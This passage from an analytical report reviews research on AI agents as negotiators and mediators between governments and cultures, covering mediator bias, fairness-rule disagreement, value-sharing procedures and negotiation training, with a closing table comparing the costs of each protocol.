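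Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, are also optimistic about mediators with ties to one side. They argue that cultural ties can make a mediator more acceptable and strengthen the belief that it can deliver concessions, especially if it acts even-handedly. Their evidence comes from laboratory research and anecdotes about human mediators.

However, a national lean in a language model may differ from the bias that Kydd describes. Kydd's mediator wants one side to gain but judges the facts as well as it can, whereas a language model's lean could also distort its judgment. The models that simulated Security Council votes overestimated how agreeable Western governments had been. Trusting such a model as an adviser could lead Beijing to underestimate American resolve. Before accepting a mediator, both governments should test its forecasts on past disputes,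 including some in which their own side held firm and some in which it gave way.

A third party's bias matters much less in an escrow, because the third party only compares two numbers, and a short program can do that. Governments could leave the price to such a program and use a mediator only for questions that require judgment.

### Testing models as mediators between cultures

In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can mediate quarrels over cultural values. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,661 conversations between characters from different countries, using scenarios based on the World Values Survey. In one conversation, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. A mediator tries to turn the argument toward something both want, such as a pleasant place to live.

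Six models first chose the turn at which a mediator should step in. The right answer was always between the third and eighth of ten turns, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The models were right 11% to 36% of the time. Most chose a turn before the conflict had started, and the turns they chose usually contained fewer signs of conflict than the other turns. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy for five of the six.

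The models then wrote a mediator's message at the correct turn. Lee and colleagues scored the characters' later remarks on a six-step scale, which runs from failing to notice cultural differences to being comfortable in several cultures. The messages raised the addressed character's score by an average of 0.7 to 1.4 steps. Adding instructions on how to treat characters at each step raised the range slightly, to between 0.7 and 1.5.

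Training three of the smaller models on similar conversations raised their accuracy in timing interventions from 11–33% to 92–98%. Part of that gain may come from learning to recognise how GPT-4o-mini starts an argument, since the researchers created each conflict by instructing it to start one at a chosen turn. In conversations where both the original and trained versions of a model stepped in at the right turn, the content of the mediation clearly improved for only two of the three models.

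GPT-4o-mini also wrote the example mediations and labelled the stages, and all the conversations were in English. The six models are old, so newer ones may time their interventions better. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a character can also sound more accepting out of politeness.

The test reveals little about bargaining errors because it doesn't measure whether Ryan can predict Mia's next move, or what either would refuse. A government may also object to the goal, because it hires an agent to represent its values, not to soften them. A mediator for two governments would need a different test, in which each agent estimates the other's limit and priorities before and after the mediator speaks.

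### Knowing the limits and disagreeing about fairness

Suppose both electricity agents know the limits are 60 and 100. The seller's agent thinks the two sides should gain equally, which means a price of 80. The buyer's agent thinks a fair price is 10% above the seller's next-best offer, which means 66. Both governments prefer either price to no deal, but if each agent insists on its own rule, the talks fail even though neither has misjudged the other's limit.

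Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this kind of failure with a version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The players' payoffs might look like this:

| Both choose | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
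| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three rules that treat the players impartially select different outcomes. Maximising the total payoff selects Bach, and maximising the worse-off player's payoff selects Stravinsky. Maximising the product of the two payoffs selects a coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

Fairness rules can still exclude some demands. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, one option gives the first player 15 and the second player 10, while the other gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second option, but no impartial rule would select it. Disagreement is a problem when several options are defensible.

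The researchers trained simple agents (not language models) separately and then had them play each other repeatedly. The agents learned to cooperate according to a given rule and to punish a partner that stopped cooperating. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In the concert game and a more complex coin-collecting game, agents did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners when both used the same fairness rule, and much worse when their rules differed.

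Every agent knew the other's payoffs exactly, so better information about limits or priorities couldn't have helped. But in the coin game, an agent sometimes thought the other was cheating, and punished it, when it was actually following a different fairness rule. Two governments' agents could make the same mistake if one saw the other's demand for equal gains as greed.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable fairness rules instead of a single one. A flexible agent starts with one rule and picks again from its set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain by a fairness rule. In the concert game, cooperation failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. Results also improved significantly in the coin game when at least one agent was flexible.

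Flexible agents are easier to exploit. If player 2 accepts either rule and player 1 accepts only the highest-total rule, they will choose Bach, and player 2 will get 1 instead of 2. Each government therefore has a reason to send an agent that accepts only the rule it likes best, but if both do so, their agents will fail to agree. Bargainers have the same incentive to seem obstinate about price.

One remedy is for the governments to choose a rule before they know which side it will favour. They might agree to divide the surplus equally in every electricity sale for the next ten years, during which either could be the seller. They would still have to work out the surplus, and each could exaggerate its limit to get a better price. The rule therefore works well only if the limits are reported honestly or verified.

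The experiments also depended on a designer listing the possible rules and on agents recognising which one a partner was following. With real governments, an agent may struggle to tell a sincere principle from one its partner adopted to gain an advantage.

### Do agents with opposed values understand each other better, or just agree more?

When Zhang and colleagues let their national agents debate freely, the American and Thai agents drifted toward the American position. In the researchers' own, more structured procedure, each agent starts with a list of its culture's principles and gives each one a weight. A program then calculates weights at which neither agent could raise its score by changing only its own. Each agent reads the other's weights and proposes a new principle. The process stops when no new principle would improve either agent's score.

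In one example, an agent representing English-speaking culture and one representing African-Islamic culture both settled on respect for sovereignty as their main principle, with weights of 0.62 and 0.61. Other principles, including human rights, remained, but with lower weights.

Across the seven pairs, the procedure scored 84% on the researchers' measure of acceptance, while debate and a single round of revision each scored around 40%. The measure is based on how predictable each agent's text is to the other agent's model. The published formula divides the final gap between the agents by the starting gap, so a high score would be a bad sign, but the researchers treat it as a good one. On a second measure, agents kept 56% of their original positions on ten basic values, compared with 50% under the other two procedures.

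Neither measure shows that the agents predicted each other better. The procedure gives each agent the other's weights, so it has less to predict. Sharing weights could help governments draft a joint declaration. In a sale, an agent would have reason to misstate its weights, and the experiment didn't test what happens if one does.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) changed the agents themselves. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself over 1,100 dilemmas. In a similar test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One agent wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model's solution was to guide the client toward confessing voluntarily.

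The agents had up to seven turns to agree. Another model scored any solution they agreed on from 0 to 5, with higher scores for solutions that increase people's knowledge, concern for others, ability to act and capacity to adapt. A negotiation without agreement scored 0. During training, the agreement rate in test cases rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A separate judge model chose the trained model's solutions over the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons it judged consistently. When the researchers trained the same model toward the same goals without a negotiating partner, the judge chose its solutions only about 40% of the time.

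This is evidence of more agreement and somewhat better solutions, but not of better prediction. Each agent had to infer the other's objective from the conversation, but the researchers don't report testing whether it could name that objective before and after training. They also warn that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

The scoring makes that risk worse, because an agent that always gets 0 for walking away learns to prefer any acceptable-sounding deal to none, even when the two sides' limits don't overlap. The agent also trained only against copies of itself, and a stubborn counterpart might exploit its willingness to settle. Safer training would include cases where the limits don't overlap and reward agents for recognising them. The personas represented opposing priorities, such as low cost and high quality, so the effect on agents with different national values is unknown.

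### What each protocol costs

The protocols correct different errors, and a government could combine several of them. It might use a choice of packages to discover priorities and then an escrow to set the price.

| Protocol | Error it addresses | Evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly questions | Wrong guesses about priorities | AI agents closed more deals; nobody measured their beliefs | Agents may reveal too much |
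| A choice of packages | Wrong guesses about priorities | Better terms and joint gains in experiments with people | The principal must value every issue |
| Exchange of exact limits | Wrong guesses about limits | More even deals for some AI models, less even for others | Loss of secrecy; limits are hard to verify |
| Briefing on the counterpart's country | Wrong guesses about the next move | An agent with country data outscored people in three countries | Stereotyping and outdated information |
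| Settlement escrow | Wrong inferences from open offers | Miller and Gertner's model; more settlements in a laboratory test | Shaded figures can lose the deal; suits price better than other terms |
| Mediator's report on resolve | Misjudged resolve | Kydd's model favours a biased mediator; later data favour an impartial one | A credible report can encourage larger demands |
| AI mediator in a cultural dispute | Misunderstood values | Lee and colleagues found poor timing before training, using synthetic conversations | Pressure on a party to soften its values |
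| Several acceptable fairness rules | Mistaking another fairness rule for cheating | Stastny and colleagues found more cooperation in simple games | A rigid counterpart can exploit a flexible agent |
| Structured search for shared principles | Drift toward one side's values | Zhang and colleagues found more balanced statements in seven pairs | Untested with limits or dishonest agents |
| Training agents to reach agreement | Failure to find a compromise | Anantaprayoon and colleagues raised agreement from about 91% to 97% | Agents may accept deals they should refuse |
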